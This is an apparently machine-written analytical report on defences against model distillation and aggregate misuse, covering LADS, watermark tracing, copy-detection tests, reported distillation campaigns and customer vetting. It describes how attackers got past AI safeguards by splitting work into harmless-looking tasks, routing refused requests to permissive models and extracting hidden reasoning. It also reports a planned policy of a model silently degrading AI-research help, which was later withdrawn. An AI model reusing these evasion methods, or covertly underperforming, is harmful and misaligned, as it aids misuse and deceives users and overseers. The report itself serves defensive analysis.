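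In this method, called LADS, the provider sorts requests into groups by meaning and counts how many requests each account has made in each group. The group and the count determine the seed. An account's first question about fractions, for example, always gets the first seed for fractions, and its second question gets the second. A single account never gets the same seed twice, so the answers it receives are as varied and as good as before. But if 50 accounts each ask the same first question, they all receive the same answer, and the person who controls them gets one example instead of 50.

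Part of a copy's error on new questions comes from having too little data. With $K$ accounts that each ask $T$ questions, the usual upper limit on this part shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{KT}$. In the extreme case where all accounts receive the same series of answers, it shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so with 50 accounts the limit is about seven times higher ($\sqrt{50} \approx 7$). The effect weakens as the questions spread over more groups, because fewer answers then coincide.

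To test LADS on language models, Diao and colleagues had a large source model answer each question in ten different wordings, as if different accounts had asked. They assumed the provider would match the seeds correctly 70% of the time.

| Test | Copy | Before training | After ordinary answers | After LADS answers | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | Llama 3.1 8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% | 64% |
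| School maths (GSM8K) | DeepSeek-Math 7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% | 74% |
| Harder maths (MATH) | Llama 3.1 8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% | 61% |
| Harder maths (MATH) | DeepSeek-Math 7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% | 81% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | Qwen2.5 7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% | 56% |

The copies kept between 56% and 81% of their gains, so LADS weakens copying but does not prevent it. Its effect also depends on how well the provider groups requests. In a test on image models with 50 simulated accounts, full matching raised the copy's error score from 8.5 to 29.8. When the provider grouped only 70% of requests correctly and shared only part of the randomness, the score rose only to 9.2. The researchers give no formal guarantee against a copier who learns how the groups work.

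A person with one account loses nothing under this defence. Research teams that send equivalent questions from many accounts would get less varied answers, and Diao and colleagues recommend that providers offer them separate access. Matching answers would also reveal when strangers had asked the same thing. If thirty pupils each asked for the same essay in the same words, as their first request on that subject, they could all hand in the same text.

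### Watermarks that carry over into a copy

A provider can also mark text by changing the source of randomness in a model's word choices. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a method that Google DeepMind developed and Anthropic adopted to comply with the European Union's AI Act. When several words would fit equally well, the method uses a secret key and the few preceding words to choose one, instead of an arbitrary random number. Readers notice no difference, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices in a long text follow it.

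Anthropic's own tests found no effect of the watermark on quality. The company is also adding it to models released before August 2026, according to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. The watermark does not identify a user or account, so finding it in another model would not reveal who had collected the answers. It is sparser in factual text and code, where often only one word is right.

If a copy trains on enough watermarked text, its own writing can show a faint preference for the same choices. An existing test counts those choices. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, developed a more sensitive one. An auditor asks the suspect model about 1,900 questions, then calculates how the parameters of a small separate model would shift if it trained on the suspect's answers. The auditor repeats the calculation with text that the source model wrote under the real key,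 and again under each of 999 decoy keys that the provider never used for its service. After removing the shifts that any text on the subject would cause, the auditor checks whether the suspect's shift resembles the real key's more than the decoys'. The result is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of decoys at least as similar as the real key}}{1{,}000}.$$

If no decoy is as similar as the real key, $p$ is 0.001. A model that wasn't trained on the altered outputs would produce this result only once in a thousand audits, because the real key would be no more likely to rank first than any decoy.

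Chang and colleagues, who work at Meta, trained 1,200 copies on watermarked maths solutions, starting from 24 different models. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, their test detected 79% of the copies when the watermark depended on one preceding word and 45% when it depended on three. The older test detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively. Most of the copies that went undetected had learned little maths. The new test flagged none of 50 models trained on unmarked text. Even so, at that false-positive rate, an auditor would wrongly flag about ten of every 10,000 models that had not been trained on watermarked text.

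Further training affects the signal very unevenly. The table shows the share of copies detected at a 1% false-positive rate, by the number of preceding words the watermark used.

| What happened after copying | One word | Three words |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 95% |
| Compression to 8-bit numbers | 100% | 99% |
| Reinforcement learning (rewards for good answers) | 100% | 93–100% |
| Fine-tuning on maths in several languages | 16% | 4% |
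| Fine-tuning on general reasoning | 1% | 1% |

A detection rate of 1% is no better than chance at this setting. But the watermark was still present in the parameters, and an auditor who had both the parameters and the text used for copying could detect at least 82% of the fine-tuned models. This requires much more access than asking the model questions.

Detection also depends on how closely the auditor's questions match the training data. In one test of 100 copies with the one-word watermark, questions from the same collection of maths problems as the training data exposed all of them at a 1% false-positive rate. Questions from another maths collection exposed 74%, GSM8K problems 14%, programming questions 5% and general chat 1%. A clean result is therefore no evidence about subjects the auditor did not try. When 10% or less of the training text carried the watermark, detection was no better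 than chance.

*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) tries to make the mark carry over more strongly to models trained on the outputs. It uses a proxy model to choose the mark, much as Savani and colleagues use one to choose unhelpful words. The method achieved a better trade-off between text quality and detection than a standard watermark.

### Tests that need no watermark

Copies of older models, or of models whose providers never marked their text, require a different kind of evidence. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare a suspect with an earlier version of itself. For each possible source model $T$, they calculate

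$$s_T = \ell_{\text{earlier}}(T) - \ell_{\text{suspect}}(T),$$

where $\ell$ is the average error a model makes when it predicts $T$'s text token by token. Suppose the earlier version has an error of 1.2 on text from model A and the suspect has 0.8, while on text from model B the error fell only from 1.1 to 1.0. The scores are 0.4 and 0.1. The suspect improved much more at predicting A, so A is the likelier source. Looking at the suspect alone would be misleading, because some models' text is easy for any model to predict.

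The test identified the correct source from four candidates for all 19 copies that the researchers had trained themselves, and from ten candidates for all seven public models known to derive from DeepSeek-R1. In a smaller trial, it identified the source of a copy trained on only 32 answers, far fewer than the roughly 1,000 that Kaunismaa and colleagues consider enough for significant uplift.

Deciding whether a model is a copy at all proved harder than picking its source from a list of suspects. The test names a source only if the best score beats the second best by a set margin. When the researchers chose the margin using other copies of the same source models, the test detected 13 of the 19 copies, and it named no source when they removed the true one from the list. When they chose the margin using only copies of different source models, the test named the wrong source for 5 of the 19.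 A provider would have to calibrate the test for its own model.

The test again worked much better on copies of models that write out their reasoning, detecting all 12 copies of two such models but only one of seven copies of a model that does not. When Rawat and colleagues gave the test only DeepSeek-R1's final answers, it never identified DeepSeek-R1 as the source. The test also needs the suspect model's probability for each token and an earlier version of that model for comparison.

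Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, a short conference paper, replace the earlier version with purpose-built models. They trained 50 models on a source model's reasoning and 50 on standard answers to the same questions, then measured how well each predicted the source's text. For a suspect $f$, they add up the evidence over all questions:

$$\Lambda(f) = \sum_i \ln \frac{\text{likelihood of } f\text{'s score on question } i \text{ if it is a copy}}{\text{likelihood of the same score if it is not}}.$$

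One question provides very little evidence of copying, but evidence from many questions adds up. If each of 500 independent questions made copying 2% more likely relative to the alternative, together they would make it about 20,000 times more likely ($1.02^{500} \approx 20{,}000$). In the experiment, single questions separated copies from other models with an AUC of about 0.67, while the total across questions separated them perfectly. At a false-positive rate of about 2%, the test caught every copy and flagged no independent model.

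That result comes from one small source model and one type of small copy. The auditor also needs to know which questions the copier asked, so the provider must already have found the campaign in its logs. Chen and Du add that training the comparison models could be expensive for the largest systems. They also assumed that the suspect model's owner used the same training procedure as the auditor.

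### What this means for dangerous skills

These studies covered maths, programming, images and general reasoning. No published study appears to have tested whether altered answers reduce the uplift from an elicitation attack, or whether tracing works on a model that learned hazardous chemistry from harmless answers.

The results for maths problems may not hold for chemistry procedures. Antidistillation sampling needs a measure of the copy's errors on the task that the provider wants to protect. A computer can check the answers to maths problems, but the better grading method in Kaunismaa and colleagues' study missed about half of the mistakes inserted into chemistry procedures. A provider would therefore have to adjust the source model's wording using a much less reliable measure. Small losses in quality would also harm legitimate users more in a laboratory procedure than in a maths solution.

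LADS avoids that risk because it does not make any single answer worse. But it makes similar questions less valuable only when they come from different accounts. Diao and colleagues rely on other safeguards to catch a copier who uses one account, arguing that collecting a large dataset quickly would stand out. Their image test used a million requests, but collecting 1,000 answers would stand out far less, so a provider could not rely on volume alone.

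These methods do little against a decomposition attack, because the altered answers are meant to stay useful to readers and the attacker trains no model that could be traced.

Tracing works against an elicitation attack only if someone can examine the model. A company that sells a copy or publishes its parameters lets auditors do this, and the prospect of exposure may deter it. Someone who trains a model for private misuse will not let the provider test it. Investigators who seized such a model could use these tests to find out where its skills came from, but too late to prevent the training. A positive result would show only that the model had learned from certain answers, which is also true of many harmless models.

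### Should users know that an answer has changed?

A provider can apply antidistillation sampling and LADS to all users. It could also alter only the answers it sends to suspected distillers, as US agencies advised in September 2026. It would then have to decide whether to tell the people affected.

Anthropic had faced a similar choice in June 2026, though it concerned people who wanted help building AI systems rather than people who collected answers as training data. The documentation for Claude Fable 5 stated that the model would detect requests for help with developing advanced language models and limit its effectiveness on them without notifying the user. Willison (2026) reported in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that, after protests, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and made the limit visible. Flagged requests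 would go openly to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and programs using the API would receive a reason for the refusal.

Anthropic originally argued, on practical grounds, that a hidden safeguard would let it release the model sooner and with very few false positives. People can probe a visible safeguard by learning about its limits from each refusal, so it must be robust before release, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower. The same reasoning applies to distillation. Someone collecting a model's answers as training data can discard a refusal and try again, but may train on an answer that is subtly worse.

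The argument against secrecy is that users who unknowingly receive a worse answer may build on it, whereas users who are openly refused can rephrase the request, appeal or use another service. In June, the documentation already mentioned the limit, but users still objected that they would not know when it applied to them. Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop this category of refusals.

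For suspected distillers, the strength of each argument depends on how often the provider suspects the wrong people. In Khilar's experiments, groups of customers running a maths test set off one monitor in about 80% of weeks. If the provider had silently altered their answers, they would have measured a worse model than the one on sale without being able to tell.

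## What AI companies and agencies have observed in use

AI companies have reported two kinds of activity that filters tend to miss when they check one exchange at a time. Some users split harmful projects into harmless-looking tasks, and some AI developers collected millions of answers to train their own models.

### Projects split into innocent-looking tasks

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to target about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. The hackers divided each intrusion into small technical tasks and gave them to Claude without the context that would have revealed their purpose. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in for only a few decisions per intrusion. The operation's persistence led Anthropic to notice suspicious activity in mid-September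 2025. The company then spent ten days combining evidence from different sessions and accounts to work out how far the operation extended.

Only part of this was aggregate misuse in the strict sense. Probing a company's network without permission harms the company even if nobody combines the result with anything else. The tasks looked harmless because Claude lacked one fact, that the networks' owners had not agreed to them. A user's history can reveal this, for example when the same user starts probing a tenth unrelated organisation. The history helps less when every piece really is harmless and only the plan for combining them is harmful.

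Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports that every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals, has since adopted this way of working. One Iranian operator's attempts to build surveillance tools allow a rough comparison between whole and divided tasks. Claude refused nine in ten of the openly malicious requests, about the same rate as for whole tasks in Kothamasu and colleagues' experiments. Its safeguards were less consistent in later, smaller sessions, when the operator split the work into ordinary web-development jobs. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for those jobs, so the size of the drop is unknown.

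The developer of a network of dating apps used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas while advertising the service as fully human. The personas talked with at least 25,000 real people during two weeks of April 2026. Each exchange looked like ordinary role play, and no single exchange revealed the false advertising that made it a fraud.

Anthropic also describes four cases in which developers of software for conventional weapons spread their work over many sessions to hide its purpose. One group, in northern Yemen, was developing guided weapons. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests but not all, and the group went on to test-fire a rocket. The test seems to have failed, since the group returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic closed the accounts, but by then the group had built simulation software that runs without Claude.

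That outcome weakens one of a provider's advantages against decomposition, which is that the attacker must return for each new task. An attacker who uses the answers to build a lasting tool may not need to return.

Anthropic connected nine accounts to a Russian team that was writing software for military drones, but eight of them held only ordinary freelance work. A monitor that treated every conversation on a linked account as part of the project would have been wrong about those eight.

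Anthropic says that a case of Russian military procurement was particularly hard to detect because each request, such as a price inquiry or a supplier search, seemed mundane. However, the buyer had also asked Claude to write briefings that openly described the plan as a way around European trade controls. A more careful buyer would not have left this evidence, so published cases probably overrepresent careless users.

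The five biology cases are harder to interpret. In May 2026, a classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application for risky research on a virus. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. The platform's developer had set it up to use a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse. The service gave regular customers the kind of model combination that Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt had tested in experiments.

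Anthropic discovered the platform because its classifier had blocked part of the work. A response classifier can therefore help against aggregate misuse even if it recognises only a small part of a project, as long as someone investigates the user's other activity. In this case, though, the operator regained access within days of the ban.

In another biology case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models had limited the work to its weakest ones, and the company judged that those models gave mostly clerical help. In two other cases, the classifiers largely failed to impede the work. They are designed to stop novices from making known weapons, but these scientists were designing new molecules that might become medicines or poisons.

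Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm. When it reviewed 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The cases are good evidence that scientists get around limits on access, but little evidence that anyone has combined harmless answers to make a biological weapon.

### Campaigns to copy commercial models

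Reported cases of distillation involve much more traffic. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. The companies mainly wanted skills that make a commercial model more useful, such as reasoning, writing code and using software tools.

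In its September report, Anthropic added Alibaba, Xiaomi, SenseTime and Zhipu (called Z.ai outside China). Alibaba's campaign was the largest Anthropic had measured, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. Anthropic also counted over 23 million exchanges from Moonshot in the same months, over 12.1 million from DeepSeek in 14 days, over 3.4 million from Zhipu in 17 days and over 400,000 from Xiaomi in 20 days.

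The totals cover different periods, so comparing them can be misleading. Alibaba's total is about twelve times DeepSeek's, but if Alibaba's campaign ran for all 92 days, it averaged 1.6 million exchanges a day, only about twice DeepSeek's rate. DeepSeek's rise from 150,000 exchanges in the February report to 12.1 million could reflect a bigger campaign, better detection or both.

Not every exchange is a training example. Anthropic attributed more than three million exchanges over ten days in June to Zhipu, which used most of them to clean up material it had already collected.

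Google has reported a single campaign that sent over 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. On September 30, 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described a more specialised operation, which tried to extract "protected reasoning", the working that a model produces before its answer and that the company withholds from users. The operators used a flaw to get the model itself to reproduce the hidden text, without breaking into OpenAI's systems.

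Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that the activity began at a low level on July 1. On July 24 and 25, OpenAI saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fit the same extraction pattern. By July 28, when the company stopped the operation, it had counted 15,000 suspicious users.

Some of these reports give the number of both requests and accounts, so readers can calculate the average number of requests per account.

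| Campaign | Period | Requests | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | 1 day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, requests from its own customers | 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |
| Campaign against OpenAI | 2 days | 16,000 | 4,000 | 2 |

A cap on requests per account might have slowed Alibaba's campaign, but a cap low enough to hinder the other three would have made the service useless to many ordinary customers. Detectors that study one account at a time would have struggled too. PRADA, for example, needs about 100 measurements from a client before it can judge that client's queries. These conclusions rest on averages per account, though, and each campaign may have had a few very busy accounts that were easier to notice.

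### What gave the campaigns away

Companies recognised the campaigns by looking at several signs together. High volume, repetitive prompts, shared payment details and coordinated timing can each have an innocent explanation, but unrelated customers are much less likely to show all of them at once.

Anthropic found identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing across accounts in DeepSeek's traffic. It also says a hallmark of distillation is prompts that concentrate on the skills most valuable for training. That sign is ambiguous by itself because it also fits the customers' tests that set off Khilar's monitor.

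The timing of traffic can also connect it to events elsewhere. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic also checked the campaign's timing against MiniMax's public product plans. Anthropic caught the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, so Anthropic could follow the process from data collection to launch.

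On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) issued a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. It recommends that providers look for three further signals: heavy use relative to the subscription price, new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and traffic on the scale of a large business. Providers can check all three without reading users' prompts. The advisory also recommends that companies subtly alter answers to suspected distillers and share intelligence with one another.

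Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek silently sent some of their own customers' requests to Claude and collected the exchanges for training. Moonshot's customers believed that its Kimi model had written the answers. Because the requests came from ordinary users, the two companies did not need to imitate such users. Khilar had identified this kind of relay as the hardest case for a monitor with access only to queries.

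Anthropic therefore relies partly on metadata, information about a request other than its content, such as the network address it came from. It uses metadata to find accounts that belong to proxy services, then tries to identify the organisation behind the activity. Closing accounts one at a time achieves little against these services. Just Security notes that new accounts replaced banned ones within hours. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

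SenseTime got some of its training data by buying conversations that other people had held with Claude through intermediaries, which had logged and sold them. Even perfect monitoring of queries from SenseTime's own accounts would not have detected this collection.

SenseTime also used Claude to write its data-processing software and to run its training, which may be how Anthropic learned of the purchases. Alibaba and Zhipu used Claude in developing their own models too. A provider normally can't see what happens to answers after someone collects them, but these companies did part of the later work on Anthropic's own service. Someone who trained a model privately with other tools would not leave this evidence.

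### The evidence for naming particular companies

Detecting a campaign is easier than proving who ran it. In February, Anthropic said it was highly confident in all three of its attributions. It used request metadata to trace DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and it matched metadata from Moonshot's campaign to the public profiles of senior staff. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. This is the right kind of evidence, but Anthropic has published only descriptions of it, not the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check it.

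OpenAI attributes a "core cluster" of the July activity to people working for Moonshot, but says it is unclear whether all the activity was related. Its count of 15,000 suspicious users may therefore include accounts that Moonshot did not control. Johnson, of CyberScoop, points out that OpenAI's post cites no technical evidence for the attribution. OpenAI told CyberScoop that it was withholding further information for security reasons.

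The US government makes the broadest claims. According to ASIS International, the White House alleged in an April 2026 memo that China was running campaigns through tens of thousands of proxy accounts. In September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness, and that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy.

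Five of the six companies the agencies named also appear in Anthropic's September report. This overlap is weaker confirmation than two independent reports would provide, because the agencies may have relied partly on information from the AI companies.

Some of the advisory's dates also conflict. It says DeepSeek trained its R1 and V3 models on data collected from a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. DeepSeek's later updates to both of its models might explain how newer data reached them, but not how DeepSeek collected data from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 before their release. The error doesn't disprove the general accusation, but the advisory's details need checking before anyone relies on them.

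The tracing tests that Rawat and colleagues developed could in principle provide independent evidence, since anyone can download open-weight models such as Kimi and compare different versions. But their test failed when it had only the source model's final answers, and Anthropic and OpenAI withhold their models' full reasoning. A positive result also wouldn't show who had collected the text, because Claude's answers circulate widely and a developer could train on them without having run a campaign.

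### Denials and the charge of hypocrisy

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American allegations on September 9, the day after the agencies published their advisory. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the ministry said that the allegations lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a widely used, neutral technique. Anthropic and the agencies agree that distillation is legitimate in general. The ministry's defense of the technique does not address their complaint that the companies used false identities, evaded regional restrictions and broke the terms of service.

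The accused companies have said little. After the February report, the training company AI CERTs wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not commented publicly, though its articles are a weak source for this kind of claim. CyberScoop asked Moonshot about OpenAI's accusation and had received no reply when it published its article. Silence is weak evidence either way, because a company may have legal or political reasons not to comment.

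Critics also accuse the American companies of hypocrisy because they trained their own models on other people's work, often without permission. The Decoder reported Google's and OpenAI's complaints about data theft with the aside "yes, you read that right". AI CERTs cites critics who point to litigation over data Anthropic copied and suggest the company may be emphasising foreign threats to influence policy.

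This criticism may reduce sympathy for the companies, but it isn't evidence against the traffic they reported. Their interests are still a good reason to want outside confirmation. In the same February report, Anthropic argued that the campaigns strengthened the case for export controls on advanced chips, a policy it already supported. A company in that position has more reason to publicise large campaigns by Chinese competitors than evidence that distillation contributed little to those competitors' models.

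### Anthropic's October defences

By September 2026, Anthropic had made Claude's reasoning harder to collect. Claude provided a summary instead of its full internal reasoning, which makes a stolen transcript less useful for training. With the model Fable 5.1, Anthropic also stopped new API accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation that contains protected reasoning, because attackers had used such edits to expose the reasoning.

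On October 12, Anthropic announced that newer methods had worked well. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggests that distillers now harvest around 90% to 99% less data. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story, more specifically reports that the number of reasoning tokens distillers extract is now "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". The two statements probably describe the same result, since a tenfold fall is 90% and a hundredfold fall is 99%.

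The result therefore covers only hidden reasoning. If a distiller gave up on the reasoning and collected a million ordinary answers instead, the defence would have succeeded completely by this measure, but the distiller would still have a large training set. Kaunismaa and colleagues obtained their uplift in hazardous chemistry from harmless answers, so Anthropic's figure does not show how much these defences would reduce an elicitation attack.

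The remaining amount can also be substantial. Over ten days in June, Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges in which Zhipu was cleaning up reasoning that it had captured from Claude. If the new defences cut a collection of that size by 99%, and the pieces were of similar length, about

$$770{,}609 \times 0.01 \approx 7{,}700$$

would remain. With a 90% cut, about 77,000 would. A company that wants to train a general commercial model would find either number a severe restriction. But Kaunismaa and colleagues consider about 1,000 examples enough for significant uplift in a narrow field, so even the larger reduction might not stop someone with a narrow aim.

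Anthropic puts the false-positive rate below 0.1%, according to *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese technology site DoNews. The effect on customers depends on what the company counted. If the rate applies to requests, a developer whose software sends 10,000 a day could have up to ten wrongly blocked daily. If it applies to accounts, up to one legitimate customer in 1,000 could face restrictions.

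Campaign size affects how useful such a rate is. On a service with one million accounts, a monitor might flag 90% of distillers' accounts and 0.1% of innocent ones. If distillers control 24,000 accounts, the monitor flags 21,600 of them and about 976 innocent ones, so roughly 96% of flags are correct. If the only attacker has ten accounts, the monitor flags nine of them and about 1,000 innocent ones, so fewer than 1% of flags are correct. A safeguard that works well against industrial distillation could be almost useless for finding a small group.

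Legitimate developers also face problems that a false-positive rate doesn't measure. Many programs edit earlier messages for ordinary reasons, such as shortening a long conversation to save money, and the Fable 5.1 restriction limits new accounts' ability to do this. Summaries also give developers less information for working out why an agent made a mistake. Neither problem counts as a false positive, because the restriction applies to innocent and malicious users alike.

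How well the defences will hold up is uncertain. DoNews reports that Anthropic considers them roughly as robust as its safeguards against help with biological weapons, but no outside group appears to have published a test of them. In an earlier case described in the September report, a company sent over 12,000 requests, each testing a different way to extract Claude's reasoning. The vast majority failed, but the company used the few successful methods in a larger campaign. A high average blocking rate can therefore give false confidence if an attacker can find one method that works and repeat it.

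Anthropic measured how much reasoning distillers extracted but not how much worse the models they trained became, so the effect on those models is also uncertain. Distillers might compensate by collecting more answers, buying transcripts from resellers or switching to another company's model. The measurement also excludes reasoning taken by distillers whom Anthropic mistakes for ordinary customers.

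### No reported elicitation attack aimed at weapons

No company or government agency appears to have publicly reported a real elicitation attack aimed at weapons. The campaigns described here were meant to add skills to commercial models, while the weapons developers in Anthropic's September report used Claude's help directly in their projects.

The closest case is Zhipu's attempt to copy hacking skills. According to Anthropic, Zhipu prepared security exercises before releasing its GLM-5.3 model and planned to train on a leading American model's solutions. It first tried Claude Fable but gave up because the model's safeguards against cyber misuse made the attempt less effective. It then switched to another American company's top model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers, choosing both because its staff judged their safeguards to be weaker.

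The Zhipu case shows that refusals can interfere with training as well as with direct misuse, and that one company's safeguards have limited effect when a distiller can choose among several capable models. It differs from an elicitation attack, which relies on harmless questions about neighbouring subjects, because Zhipu was asking directly about security. Zhipu was also building a general product, and security skills also help people find and repair flaws.

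General distillation might spread dangerous skills even when nobody intends it. Anthropic says its research found that a model distilled from a leading one can help people achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or cybersecurity, even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects. Anthropic gives no figures, and the finding seems to conflict with Kaunismaa and colleagues' result that uplift in chemistry fell steeply as the training subject became less similar. Both could be true, because Kaunismaa and colleagues trained on at most 10,000 examples, while commercial campaigns collected millions and may have improved a model's reasoning in general.

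The lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that none has happened. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign generated 1,000 exchanges about every half minute. An attacker who needed only 1,000 harmless answers on one scientific subject could collect them over several weeks, asking questions no faster than a diligent student, and use them to train an open-weight model on a private computer. The provider's logs would contain ordinary scientific questions and no record of the training. Nobody would have a reason to search those logs unless someone later examined the model.

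## Access checks, information sharing and their legal limits

When requests alone do not reveal misuse, a provider can check customers' identities and learn from other companies or governments which accounts belong to known actors. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already vet customers who want access to their models' most sensitive capabilities. Companies have been slower to share information, partly because they are unsure what the law allows.

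### Checking the person instead of the request

Anthropic sells one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which differ only in their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Anyone can use Fable to look for flaws in software, but Anthropic redirects requests to exploit a flaw, and requests about professional biology, to its less capable Opus models. Only vetted customers can use Mythos, whose looser safeguards allow more professional work in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

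A bank's security team and a criminal might ask in identical words whether a flaw in the bank's software is exploitable. A response classifier has to treat them alike, but proof that one of them works for the bank tells them apart. In terms of probability,

$$\text{odds of misuse after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{misuse})}{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{legitimate use})}.$$

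If attackers and legitimate users are equally likely to send a request, reading it doesn't change the odds that the sender is an attacker. Suppose instead that one in ten attackers can pass an identity check that eight in ten legitimate users pass. Passing the check then multiplies the odds that someone is an attacker by 0.1/0.8, or one eighth, so odds of 1 in 10,000 fall to 1 in 80,000. None of the three companies appears to have published its real pass rates.

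The table compares four programmes, using the terms in OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*.

| Programme | Who can apply | What approval unlocks | Some of the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cybersecurity | Organisations and individuals | Fewer refusals for defensive work, and a specialised model after further approval | Internal use only, no resale or access for outsiders |
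| OpenAI, biology | Organisations | OpenAI's main models for approved research | A named person who watches for insider misuse, and notice of any misuse within 24 hours |
| Anthropic, cybersecurity | Organisations, and individuals for one of three tiers | Less blocking, including on Mythos | Stored data by default, and stricter security for higher tiers |
| Google, cybersecurity | Organisations | A specialised cybersecurity model | Background check, access for security teams only, tracking of employees' use |

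Individuals who apply to OpenAI's cybersecurity programme must show a government identity document and pass "know your customer" checks like those at banks, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Anthropic reviews each organisation for its highest tier together with the US government. Google launched its programme in September 2026 with more than 650 partners and began with governments, operators of essential services and major technology platforms, according to Flynn's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (2026).

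Approved users can still face limits. In an earlier programme for life scientists, OpenAI allowed more detailed answers on subjects with both good and bad uses but blocked help with weapons.

A provider that doesn't know its customers may also have to block all of them when ordered to block some. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled the models for all users because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*.

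### What vetting adds to monitoring

Khilar's ceiling on detection gives one reason to expect vetting to help. In the earlier example, innocent groups that looked just like the campaign were active in 10% of ordinary weeks, which limited detection to 10%. If verified identities let the provider rule out these groups in four out of five of those weeks, the ceiling rises to 50%, even though the provider has learned nothing new about the attacker.

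Anthropic's cybersecurity programme has customers link their Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud accounts to one verified identity, so the company can recognise the same customer on several platforms. A fraudulent network won't link its accounts, but as legitimate customers link theirs, it will have fewer unlinked accounts to hide among.

However, these programmes control access to answers that ordinary users cannot get, while someone who commits aggregate misuse needs only harmless answers from the ordinary service. To stop that person, a provider would have to require checks for harmless questions too. Anthropic comes close to doing this for professional biology, but unvetted users still get answers from an Opus model. In Kaunismaa and colleagues' experiments, harmless answers from a much older Opus model made good training data.

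### How much to put behind the gate

The number of legitimate users a check excludes depends heavily on how many people ask about the subject. Suppose 100,000 accounts ask about a broad subject and ten of them intend misuse. With the pass rates above, the check stops nine attackers and excludes about 20,000 legitimate users, or more than 2,200 for each attacker stopped. If the same ten attackers needed a narrow subject that only 1,000 accounts ask about, the check would exclude 198 legitimate users, or 22 for each attacker stopped.

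A narrow access check is therefore much easier to justify. Kaunismaa and colleagues' results also favour one, because uplift fell steeply as the training subject moved away from the target, so most of the benefit to an attacker lies close to the dangerous subject. A provider that gives professionals a separate means of access can also relax its safeguards for everyone else while staying cautious about the riskiest work. In August 2026, Anthropic cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%, mainly on everyday health and educational questions.

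Any narrow access check will still leave some useful answers unrestricted, and open-weight models may supply the answers it does restrict. The restrictions may also expand over time. Cremieux argues in *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* that if every new model had Fable 5's original biology restrictions, people could not ask about their own health problems or undergraduate coursework. Anthropic's August update eased that problem, which suggests that the original restrictions were much too broad.

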